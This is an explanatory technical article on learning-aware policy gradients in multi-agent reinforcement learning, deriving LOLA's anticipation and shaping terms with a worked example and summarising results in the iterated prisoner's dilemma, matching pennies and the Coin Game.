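# Learning-aware policy updates in multi-agent reinforcement learning: differentiating through another agent's learning step

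## What is a learning-aware policy update?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and adjusts it towards behaviour that earns more reward. Most methods compute this adjustment as if the other agents' policies were fixed. A learning-aware policy update instead uses a prediction of how another agent is about to change its policy, and usually differentiates through that predicted change.

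The best-known example is LOLA, which *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced for games between two or more self-interested learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) uses "learning-aware" more generally, for agents that take the learning dynamics of others into account. Another common name is opponent shaping, where "opponent" means any other agent, including a teammate.

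### Games, policies and returns

The usual model is a stochastic game. At each time step t, the environment is in a state s, and every agent i picks an action aⁱ. The actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward rⁱ. A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. In the partially observable version, an agent sees only part of the state, so it typically acts on its history of observations.

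The reward functions determine the type of game. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is another's loss. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) covers this cooperative setting. General-sum games, such as a negotiation between a buyer and a seller, allow any mixture of common and conflicting interests.

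A parameterised policy πⁱ is one that a list of numbers θⁱ specifies completely. The list may hold a handful of probabilities or all the weights of a neural network. With two agents, the expected return of agent i is

Vⁱ(θ¹, θ²) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜⁱ ],

the average discounted sum of its rewards when the agents play with parameters θ¹ and θ². (The superscripts on θ, V, π, a and r label agents and are not powers.) Both lists appear in both returns. Agent 1 controls only θ¹, but what it earns depends on θ² as well.

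To improve, agent 1 needs the gradient ∇₁V¹, the direction in θ¹ along which its return rises fastest. It rarely has a formula for V¹, but it can estimate the gradient from play:

∇₁V¹ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ¹ − b(sₜ)) ∇₁ log π¹(aₜ¹ | sₜ) ].

This is the policy gradient. Here Rₜ¹ is the discounted reward that agent 1 collects from time t onwards. The factor ∇₁ log π¹ is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more likely, and the factor in front of it makes that change large after good outcomes and negative after bad ones. The baseline b(sₜ) does not depend on the action, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and doing so can greatly reduce the noise. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this type, computes Rₜ¹ from the observed rewards after the episode ends.

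Actor-critic methods avoid that wait by learning a second component, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic V̂(s) estimates the expected return from state s. The actor's update weights each action by r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), where s′ is the next state. This weight is positive when the step went better than the critic predicted.

### The naive learner and its moving target

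A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agents as fixed. With step size δ, agent 1 makes the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²).

The flaw is in the second argument, θ². Agent 2 updates its policy at the same time as agent 1, so agent 1 has improved its policy against a θ² that agent 2 no longer uses. Agent 2 is part of agent 1's environment, so that environment changes as agent 2 learns. This is called non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls it the central difficulty of the field, because "the learning target moves" when the other agents adapt as well. Agent 1 also contributes to this movement, because its actions are part of the experience agent 2 learns from.

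Players that ignore each other's learning steps can move away from an equilibrium. In an example from *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018), one player chooses x and the other chooses y, with returns of −xy and xy respectively. The only equilibrium is the origin. Each player follows its own gradient as if the other's number were fixed, but both numbers change at once. A simultaneous gradient step of size δ moves (x, y) to (x − δy, y + δx), which multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + δ². The players therefore spiral outwards for any positive step size.

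Naive learning can avoid this failure when both agents receive the same reward. V¹ and V² are then the same function, and two simultaneous naive steps of equal size are ordinary gradient ascent on it. Amato notes that in cooperative problems, independent policy gradient methods converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions, whereas independent Q-learning, which learns the values of actions instead of a policy, may not converge. So learning awareness needs separate justifications for teams and for agents with conflicting interests.

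Convergence alone is also not enough. Most non-trivial general-sum games have infinitely many Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Some of these equilibria are bad for everyone, and the standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from non-stationarity.

### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

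Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues use the following payoffs, with agent 1's listed first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Suppose the players meet once, and let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Agent 1's expected payoff is −2 − p + 2q. Its slope in p is −1 whatever agent 2 does, so a naive learner moves steadily towards defection. By symmetry, agent 2 does the same, and both end with a payoff of −2, although mutual cooperation would give each of them −1. Agent 1 would gain from a higher q, but it cannot raise q by changing p, because the slope of agent 2's payoff in q is −1 for every value of p.

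Repeating the game changes this, because each player can react to the other's previous move. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues give each agent a policy of five probabilities, one for cooperating in the opening round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, permanent cooperation earns −1 per round, while permanent defection earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, which averages −1.92 at their discount factor of 0.96. Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium, but so is permanent mutual defection, and naive learners starting from random policies mostly end up defecting.

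Tit-for-tat works by making cooperation more rewarding for the other player. A learner whose updates ignore how its policy affects the other player's learning is not directly pushed toward such a policy.

### Ignoring, responding and influencing

An agent can take three attitudes to another agent's learning. The naive learner ignores it. The alternatives both begin with an anticipated step, a guess at what agent 2 will do next. If agent 2 is a naive learner, the guess is

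Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²),

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ² and η is the step size that agent 1 assumes for agent 2. As Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, points out, η need not match the step size agent 2 really uses. Setting it near zero gives back the naive learner, and setting it much larger is like looking several steps ahead.

Agent 1 can then evaluate its return at agent 2's predicted parameters, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), and perform gradient ascent on θ¹ while holding Δθ² constant. Letcher and colleagues named this update LookAhead. The anticipation term is the part of its gradient that comes from using agent 2's predicted parameters instead of its current ones.

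Agent 1 can also try to influence agent 2's learning step, Δθ². This step depends on θ¹ because agent 2's gradient depends on agent 1's policy. If agent 1 differentiates through that dependence, its gradient gains a shaping term, which points towards policies that make agent 2 learn in a direction that increases agent 1's expected return. LOLA introduced this term to multi-agent reinforcement learning.

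Hutter's version of the ultimatum game shows how the three attitudes differ. A proposer divides $10, either evenly or $8 to $2 in its own favour. The responder always accepts an even split and accepts the uneven one with probability q. If it refuses, both get nothing.

A responder that ignores learning raises q, since $2 is better than nothing. A responder that predicts the proposer's next step and reacts to it also raises q, because $2 is still better than nothing whatever policy it predicts. But the proposer's gradient towards fairness is proportional to 5 − 8q, so the proposer shifts towards even splits once q falls below five eighths. A responder that differentiates through the proposer's step accounts for this shift. With η set to 1, Hutter found regions of parameter space where such a responder lowers q, giving up some money now to change the offers it will receive.

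The calculation rests on a questionable assumption about timing. Letcher and colleagues object that the shaping term treats agent 2's step as a reaction to parameters agent 1 is still choosing, which agent 2 cannot see until the following step. To compute Δθ², agent 1 also needs agent 2's parameters, rewards and learning rule, or estimates of them. Ordinary opponent modelling supplies only some of this, because it predicts what another agent will do but not how its policy will change.

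### Inner and outer levels

Methods that have little to do with influencing a rival use the same calculation, and they share a two-level structure. The inner level is the predicted policy update, which turns parameters θ into θ′. The outer level is whatever the method trains by differentiating through that update. The outer parameters, φ, affect θ′, so the chain rule gives the effect of φ on any objective measured at θ′ as the derivative of the objective with respect to θ′ multiplied by the derivative of θ′ with respect to φ. A gradient that passes through one or more learning steps in this way is a meta-gradient.

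In LOLA, the outer parameters φ are agent 1's own policy parameters θ¹, and the inner update is agent 2's next learning step. The outer parameters can also belong to a reward function. *LIIR* (Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward; Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) trains teams that receive only a single collective reward, and learns an additional reward function for each agent. In the inner updates, the agents update their policies using the learned rewards. The outer update adjusts the reward functions so that the updated policies earn more of the team's real reward.

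*Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* compares learning rewards of this type to tuning hyperparameters, the settings a designer fixes before training. The learned reward corresponds to the training loss, and performance on the real task to the validation loss.

"Extra-level actor-critic" describes LIIR's arrangement of an actor and a critic with a trainable reward above them. The phrase is not a standard name, so searching for it is unlikely to find the relevant work.

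A LOLA agent has to assume the form and step size of the other agent's update. LIIR doesn't need these assumptions because its training program carries out the inner updates itself. Sharing information during training is normal for a team, but much harder to justify between agents whose owners have separate interests.

### Origins

Methods that respond to another agent's predicted learning step came first. *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (Zhang and Lesser, 2010) studied repeated games with two players and two actions each. Earlier analysis had shown that when both players use plain gradient ascent with very small steps, their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, though their strategies may keep cycling. Zhang and Lesser had each player compute its gradient against a forecast of the other's strategy. They proved that the strategies themselves then converge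 to a Nash equilibrium, provided the forecast does not reach too far ahead. The result holds even if only one player forecasts.

Differentiating through the other side's learning developed in a different field, the study of generative adversarial networks. These networks consist of a generator, which produces artificial data, and a discriminator, which tries to tell that data from real data. Training often fails because the generator concentrates on a few kinds of output and switches to others once the discriminator learns to detect them. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) computed the generator's loss after several further discriminator updates and differentiated through all of them, a method called unrolling, so that the generator's gradient included the discriminator's reaction. On a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, and with a deliberately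 small discriminator, the generator produced about 31 kinds on average without unrolling and about 327 with ten unrolled updates.

Metz and colleagues credit Pearlmutter and Siskind (2008) with first suggesting the technique for such two-sided problems. They also say that Zhang and Lesser differentiated through a step of gradient ascent. This is misleading because Zhang and Lesser's 2010 update rule holds the forecast fixed, so it has an anticipation term but no shaping term.

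Unrolled GANs differ from LOLA in two ways. First, their loss is differentiable from end to end, while a reinforcement learner usually has to estimate its gradients from sampled play. Second, the generator and discriminator compete over a single function. Once the discriminator reaches its optimum, that function is flat in the discriminator's parameters, so the generator gains nothing more from influencing them. In a general-sum game, V¹ can still slope in θ² where V² is flat, which gives agent 1 a reason to keep influencing θ².

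Later work has followed two main lines, according to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). One, like LOLA, includes the opponent's update explicitly in the agent's learning rule. The other uses meta-learning, in which an agent plays against learners over many episodes and finds out from experience how its behaviour changes theirs. A recent example is the method in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which learns the update rule itself. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs, not the opponent's parameters or rewards.

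## How is a gradient taken through another agent's learning step?

If agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner, the return it expects after agent 2's next update is

F(θ¹) = V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²).

Agent 1's parameters appear in F twice, as the first argument of V¹ and inside Δθ². Agent 2's current parameters θ² are held constant. LookAhead and the versions of LOLA all start from F but keep different parts of its gradient.

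### The chain rule and its three terms

Differentiating both occurrences of θ¹ gives

∇F = ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) + (∇₁Δθ²) ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²).

The factor ∇₁Δθ² is a Jacobian, meaning a matrix of first derivatives. It has a row for each entry of θ¹ and a column for each entry of θ², and it gives the change in agent 2's anticipated step when agent 1 changes its policy slightly. The anticipated step is already a gradient, so differentiating it again produces a second derivative:

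∇₁Δθ² = η ∇₁∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²).

Differentiating through agent 2's learning step involves the mixed second derivative of V², which takes one derivative with respect to each agent's parameters. If this derivative is zero, agent 1 does not influence the direction of agent 2's next step.

The first part of ∇F is agent 1's ordinary gradient, but at agent 2's predicted parameters instead of its current ones. Adding and subtracting the gradient at the current parameters splits it in two, so that ∇F has three terms:

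- The direct term is ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²), the naive learner's gradient.
- The anticipation term is ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) − ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²), the correction for agent 2 having moved.
- The shaping term is η ∇₁∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²) ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²).

The rightmost factor of the shaping term, ∇₂V¹, is the direction in which a move by agent 2 would benefit agent 1. Multiplying it by the mixed second derivative gives the direction in which changing θ¹ most strongly shifts agent 2's step towards agent 1's benefit.

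### A worked example

Suppose that agent 1 controls a single number x and agent 2 controls y, with returns

V¹ = 2y + xy − x² and V² = xy − y²/2.

Agent 1 does better when y is high and worse when x is large. Agent 2 does best when y equals x. The agents are at x = 1, y = 0, and agent 1 assumes a step size of η = 0.1.

Agent 1's naive gradient is y − 2x = −2. Agent 2's gradient is x − y = 1, so its anticipated step is 0.1 and the predicted y is 0.1. At the predicted y, agent 1's gradient changes from −2 to 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, so the anticipation term is 0.1. The mixed second derivative of V² is 1 and the slope of V¹ in y is 2 + x = 3, so the shaping term is 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3.

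| Update | Direct | Anticipation | Shaping | Gradient in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −2 | – | – | −2 |
| LookAhead | −2 | 0.1 | – | −1.9 |
| Original LOLA | −2 | – | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| All three terms | −2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.6 |

Substitution confirms the last row. Since y is currently 0, agent 2's learning step moves it to 0.1x. Putting y = 0.1x into V¹ gives 0.2x + 0.1x² − x² = 0.2x − 0.9x², whose derivative at x = 1 is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6.

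All four updates lower x, but the learning-aware ones lower it less because a larger x pulls y upwards, which benefits agent 1. The shaping term accounts for most of the difference here because V¹ is much steeper in y than agent 2's return is.

### The Taylor form

Foerster and colleagues did not differentiate F itself. They assumed that the anticipated step is small and replaced F with its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation around agent 2's current parameters:

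V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).

The last term is a product of two vectors that both depend on θ¹, so the product rule gives two corrections to the naive gradient:

∇F ≈ ∇₁V¹ + η (∇₁∇₂V¹) ∇₂V² + η (∇₁∇₂V²) ∇₂V¹.

Every derivative is now evaluated at the current parameters. The middle term, called the anticipation term, multiplies the mixed second derivative of agent 1's return by agent 2's gradient. The last term, called the shaping term, multiplies the mixed second derivative of agent 2's return by the gradient of agent 1's return with respect to θ².

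The two corrections are equal if the agents share one return, so that V¹ = V². They are also equal in a zero-sum game, because replacing V² with −V¹ puts a single minus sign in each. In both cases, dropping one correction only halves the total correction, to first order in η. In other general-sum games, the two corrections can point in different directions, so the choice of which to keep matters much more.

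Both corrections vanish in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Agent 1's expected payoff, −2 − p + 2q, contains no product of the two cooperation probabilities, so its mixed second derivative is zero, and so is agent 2's. All four updates are therefore the same, so predicting the other player's learning cannot lead either player away from defection. The returns in the iterated game do contain such products.

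The Taylor form and the exact gradient differ by terms of order η². They agree in the worked example because V¹ is linear in y. If V¹ also had a −y² term, the Taylor form would still give −1.6, but the exact gradient, found by substituting y = 0.1x and differentiating, would be −1.62. The gap grows quickly if agent 1 assumes a large η, which may be why Hutter, who varied η deliberately, used the exact gradient.

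### Why the original LOLA has only two terms

The original LOLA update keeps the direct and shaping terms:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₁∇₂V²) ∇₂V¹.

Foerster and colleagues treated ∇₂V¹ as a constant when differentiating the Taylor form, which removes the anticipation term. They did this because LOLA is about shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and they left the effect of the missing term to future work. Both corrections are of the same order in η, so the omission is a choice of emphasis, not a mathematical simplification. Letcher and colleagues restored the term and later needed it for their stability results. They note that LOLA-DiCE, a later version of LOLA for sampled play, also includes it.

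"LOLA" can therefore mean several different gradients. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, distinguish "exact LOLA", which differentiates F directly, from "Taylor LOLA", which differentiates the expansion. Neither matches the original update, which uses only two of Taylor LOLA's three terms. Foerster and colleagues also call one of their variants "exact" (LOLA-Ex), but because it computes derivatives from a formula for the returns instead of estimating them from play. It still uses the two-term rule.

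Sign conventions can also cause confusion. Letcher et al. and Willi et al. minimise losses, L = −V, so they write the other learner's anticipated step as −α∇₂L². They also usually use a single α for both the agent's own step size and the one it assumes for the other learner.

### LookAhead and the stop-gradient

In code, a programmer can choose between these updates with a stop-gradient. This operator, written ⊥, returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. TensorFlow calls it stop_gradient and PyTorch calls it detach. LookAhead is gradient ascent on

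V¹(θ¹, θ² + ⊥Δθ²).

The anticipated step still moves agent 2's parameters to their predicted values, but the step is now held constant during differentiation. The gradient is ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), which equals the direct term plus the anticipation term. In the worked example, fixing y at 0.1 before differentiating V¹ with respect to x gives −1.9.

Moving the stop-gradient operator ⊥ gives the original LOLA objective, V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ⊥∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²). The derivative passes through agent 2's anticipated step Δθ², but the gradient ∇₂V¹ is treated as a constant.

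Letcher and colleagues also define a partial stop-gradient, which lets through a fraction p of the derivative. The result is the LookAhead gradient plus p times the shaping term, or −1.9 + 0.3p in the example. Setting p to 1 includes all three terms in full. Their algorithm, Stable Opponent Shaping, chooses p at each update to avoid instability.

In the two-action games that Zhang and Lesser studied, each player's only parameter is its probability of choosing the first action. The mixed second derivative of a player's payoff is then a constant computed from the four entries of its payoff table. The anticipation term is the product of that constant, the other player's gradient, and the length of the forecast.

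The anticipation and shaping terms look alike, and researchers have confused them. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019) proposed competitive gradient descent, in which each update is the equilibrium of a simplified local game, and wrote that its linearised version is the same as first-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues proved that the linearised version is the same as LookAhead instead. Its correction, in terms of returns, is (∇₁∇₂V¹) ∇₂V², which contains the mixed derivative of the agent's own return and so has no shaping component.

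### A more sophisticated opponent

So far agent 1 has assumed that agent 2 is naive, which is wrong if agent 2 also uses LOLA. Higher-order LOLA replaces the assumed naive step with a LOLA step. Second-order LOLA assumes a first-order LOLA opponent, third-order assumes a second-order one, and so on. Each level adds another derivative, so second-order LOLA needs third derivatives of the returns.

In the worked example, suppose agent 2 predicts agent 1's naive step, using the same step size of 0.1. It expects x to become x + 0.1(y − 2x) = 0.8x + 0.1y. Substituting this into V² gives 0.8xy − 0.4y², whose slope in y is 0.8x at y = 0. Because agent 2 expects x to fall, it moves to 0.08x instead of 0.1x. Agent 1's return becomes 0.16x − 0.92x², and its gradient at x = 1 is −1.68. The extra level of reasoning weakens agent 1's incentive to keep x high.

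Willi and colleagues show that repeating this process does not always converge, even in simple quadratic games.

### Looking several steps ahead

Agent 1 can also keep the naive opponent and predict more of its steps. The same calculation then covers any method that differentiates through a learning process. Let W(φ, θ) be the inner objective, which the learner climbs, and U(φ, θ′) the outer objective, which depends on the parameters θ′ that the learner reaches. The learner starts at θ₀ and takes K steps:

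θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η ∂W/∂θ, with the derivative at θₖ.

Let Dₖ be the derivative of θₖ with respect to the outer parameters φ. Differentiating the update rule gives

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ (I + η Hₖ) + η Mₖ.

Here I is the identity matrix, Hₖ is the Hessian of W (its matrix of second derivatives in θ), and Mₖ is its mixed second derivative in φ and θ, both at θₖ. The matrix I + ηHₖ is the Jacobian of one inner step with respect to θₖ, and it carries earlier changes in θ forward. The term ηMₖ adds the direct effect of φ on that step.

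Applying this rule K times gives the derivative of the final parameters,

D′ = D₀P₀ + η Σᵢ MᵢPᵢ₊₁,

where i runs from 0 to K − 1. Each Pᵢ is the product of the Jacobians (I + ηHᵢ)(I + ηHᵢ₊₁)⋯ up to the last step, and the empty product after the last step is I. The meta-gradient is then

dU/dφ = ∂U/∂φ + D′ ∂U/∂θ′.

This is Proposition 3.1 of *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021), except that it includes D₀P₀, the effect of φ on the starting parameters. The proposition as stated omits D₀P₀, though its proof includes it at first. The statement also places the step size outside the derivative of the final parameters, while the proof places it inside, and the step size should be counted only once.

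In the worked example, H is −1 and M is 1 at every step, so each Jacobian is 0.9. For K = 2, D′ = 0.1 × (0.9 + 1) = 0.19. Agent 1's gradient is then (0.19 − 2) + 0.19 × 3 = −1.24, compared with −1.6 for a single step. As K grows, y approaches x and the gradient approaches +2. The gradient becomes positive at K = 7, so an agent that looks seven steps ahead raises x, while one that looks fewer steps ahead lowers it.

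A larger η is only a rough substitute for more steps. Seven steps of size 0.1 take y to about 0.52x, while a single step of size 0.7 takes it to 0.7x, because agent 2's gradient shrinks as y gets closer to x. A long prediction also has a weakness, because it holds x fixed while agent 2 learns, although agent 1 is about to change x.

### LOLA, MAML and learned rewards as special cases

Different methods make different parts of the formula vanish. With one inner step, the meta-gradients are:

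| Method | Outer parameters φ | Inner parameters θ | Simplification | Meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, all terms | Agent 1's policy | Agent 2's policy | D₀ = 0 | ∂U/∂φ + ηM₀ ∂U/∂θ′ |
| MAML | Starting policy | Policy after adaptation | D₀ = I, M₀ = 0, ∂U/∂φ = 0 | (I + ηH₀) ∂U/∂θ′ |
| Learned reward | Reward function | Agent's policy | D₀ = 0, ∂U/∂φ = 0 | ηM₀ ∂U/∂θ′ |

For LOLA, W is V² and U is V¹. The partial derivative ∂U/∂φ contains the direct and anticipation terms, and ηM₀ ∂U/∂θ′ is the shaping term.

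MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) looks for starting parameters from which a few gradient steps produce a good policy on a new task. Its outer parameters are the starting point itself, so D₀ is the identity matrix and MAML needs the term that Liu and colleagues' proposition omits. With more inner steps, its derivative D′ is P₀, the product of all the Jacobians.

A learned reward affects the real return only by changing the policy, so ∂U/∂φ is zero. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) derived this case for a single agent that updates its policy using the task's reward plus a learned one. The outer update adjusts the learned reward, as in LIIR.

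The mixed derivative is unusually simple in this case because rewards enter the policy gradient as multipliers of ∇ log π, the direction that makes an action more likely. For each action, M₀ therefore multiplies that action's ∇ log π by the discounted, weighted gradients of the learned rewards that follow it, which requires only first derivatives. LOLA's mixed derivative can't be simplified this way, because agent 1's policy affects agent 2's gradient through the whole course of play.

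Setting D₀ to zero means something different in each method. In LOLA, agent 2's current parameters are fixed when agent 1 chooses its update, so their derivative is zero. In Zheng and colleagues' method, earlier versions of the reward helped produce the current policy, and setting D₀ to zero ignores that history. The calculation also covers only one update, although the reward will influence many later ones. MAML's objective is performance after a few steps, so a small K suits it. For LOLA and for methods that adjust a learner during a single run, Liu and colleagues consider it an open question what the short calculation ultimately optimises.

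### Computation and memory

Writing out the mixed second derivative is impractical for neural networks. If each agent has a million parameters, the matrix has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes per entry. But the update uses only the matrix's product with a vector.

For the shaping term, the program computes the vector v = ∇₂V¹ and treats it as a constant. It then forms the number s = vᵀ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²) and differentiates it with respect to θ¹, which gives the desired product, (∇₁∇₂V²)v. In the worked example, v = 3 and s = 3(x − y), so the derivative in x is 3, and multiplying by η gives the shaping term of 0.3. The calculation never stores more than a few policy-sized vectors at once, apart from the intermediate values that differentiation requires.

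The K-step formula also needs only matrix-vector products if the program evaluates it backwards. The program starts with the vector u = ∂U/∂θ′. At each inner step, from last to first, it adds ηMₖu to a running total, then replaces u with u + ηHₖu. Finally, it adds D₀u and ∂U/∂φ to the total, which gives the complete meta-gradient.

Automatic differentiation software can compute such products in two ways. Forward mode calculates a Jacobian-vector product, the effect of moving the inputs in one direction, with about as much computation as evaluating the function. Reverse mode calculates a vector-Jacobian product, which gives the whole gradient of a single number in one pass but requires storing the calculation's intermediate values. Forward mode for the outer gradient avoids that storage but needs a separate pass for each outer parameter. That is reasonable for tuning one discount factor but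 not for a policy network, so implementations of LOLA and learned rewards normally use reverse mode.

Computation grows in proportion to K, and so does memory if the program keeps the intermediate values of every inner step. Checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only the learner's parameters and optimiser state at each step and recomputing the other values when needed. The program then holds intermediate values for only one step at a time, although the memory for the stored parameters and optimiser state still grows with K.

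Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) made each step more efficient still in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. Standard implementations apply reverse mode twice, once for the learner's gradient and once for the outer gradient. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for smooth functions, a program can rewrite the second-derivative products to use forward mode for one of the two levels. The gradient is mathematically the same, but the program no longer has to store the intermediate values of the inner backward pass.

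Tests of this method used language models with 57 to 306 million parameters and two, four or eight inner steps. Combined with a change that stores the inner gradients, the method cut memory for intermediate values by about 75% in 80% of configurations, and by more than 90% in the best cases. The median reduction in running time was 12%. The memory figures exclude stored parameters and checkpoints. The tests used ordinary next-word prediction, not reinforcement learning from sampled play.

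## What did agents using this gradient learn in experiments?

### Tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. With only five cooperation probabilities per agent, the expected return has a formula. The two policies determine a matrix P of transition probabilities between the four possible outcomes of a round, and

V¹ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r¹,

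where p₀ lists the probabilities of the four outcomes in the opening round and r¹ lists agent 1's payoffs. The agents could therefore compute exact derivatives without playing a single round. In a second version of the experiment, they estimated the derivatives from batches of 4,000 sampled episodes. The results cover 50 training runs for each type of learner, always paired with a learner of the same type.

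| Learners | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 |

Each agent receives a reward of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The LOLA agents cooperated most of the time, while the naive learners almost never did. The update rule does not mention reciprocity, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the emergence of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers.

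The rewards are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat percentages. If a fifth of the naive pairs had settled on mutual tit-for-tat, the average reward for naive pairs would have been about −1.8, so the 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of those pairs learned to cooperate.

The exact-gradient result has held up. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, LOLA agents averaged −1.04 and naive learners −1.98.

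Cooperation depends on how many learning steps each agent predicts. Meulemans and colleagues varied this number in LOLA-DiCE, the later version of LOLA, using exact gradients. Agents that predicted a few steps cooperated, while agents that predicted many earned low rewards against each other. A new naive learner trained against the policy of one of these many-step agents was extorted, meaning that it cooperated on terms that favoured the LOLA agent.

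The proposed explanation is that a LOLA agent starts its prediction from the other agent's current parameters. After a few predicted steps, the predicted opponent still resembles the real one, which is itself a LOLA agent. After many steps, it has become an ordinary naive learner, and the LOLA agent's only remaining incentive is to exploit it.

### Matching pennies and a tournament

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

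With exact gradients, LOLA agents played the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases and naive learners in none. With sampled gradients, the figures were 93.2% and 13.2%. Average rewards were all zero, as they must be in a symmetric zero-sum comparison, but with exact gradients their standard deviation was 0.37 for naive learners and 0.02 for LOLA agents. The naive learners drifted into nearly deterministic strategies, which are easy to exploit. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent avoids this because it predicts that exploiting the other player now will leave it exposed after that player's next learning step.

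This result is weaker evidence for shaping than the tit-for-tat result. In a zero-sum game, the shaping and anticipation corrections are equal to first order, so LookAhead would make almost the same updates as LOLA. The two methods behave differently in the prisoner's dilemma. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that LookAhead leads to unconditional defection there.

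Foerster and colleagues also entered exact LOLA in a round-robin tournament against older algorithms, including two forms of Q-learning, policy hill-climbing, and a variant of hill-climbing that learns faster when losing. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. The comparison favours LOLA somewhat because it had exact derivatives of both players' returns.

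### Is there an arms race?

If a LOLA agent gains reward by predicting how a naive learner will update, an opponent might gain reward by predicting how the LOLA agent will update. Foerster and colleagues tested this with second-order LOLA. The table gives the average reward of the learner named in each row, again in the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
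|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | Not reported |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA, whether its opponent uses naive learning, LOLA or second-order LOLA. Switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA brings no further gain. Against a LOLA agent, it lowers the switcher's reward from −1.04 to −1.17 and also lowers the opponent's. Two LOLA agents are therefore in equilibrium if these three learning rules are the only options.

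This result is narrow because the experiment used one game and one step size (δ = 0.5) and included no third-order agents. The table also lacks the entry needed to tell whether two second-order agents would be in equilibrium too. Foerster and colleagues call the results encouraging but do not claim a proof. They expected that an adversary could exploit LOLA by searching globally for a good policy instead of following gradients.

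### The Coin Game

The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a task that requires neural networks. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid that contains one coin, either red or blue. An agent that moves onto the coin collects it and earns one point. If the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. A new coin then appears.

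Cooperating means leaving the other agent's coins alone. Cooperation and retaliation each take a sequence of moves, unlike in the matrix game. An agent also has to learn to collect coins before the choice between cooperating and defecting matters.

If a fraction p of the collected coins match the collector's colour, each coin adds an average of 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 points to the agents' combined score. Agents that take every coin they can reach have p = 0.5 and gain nothing overall.

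Foerster and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks with sampled gradients, running each method ten times. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters collected their own colour about 80% of the time, which is worth 0.6 points per coin to the pair. When they had to infer those parameters, the share fell to about 60%, which is worth 0.2 points per coin.

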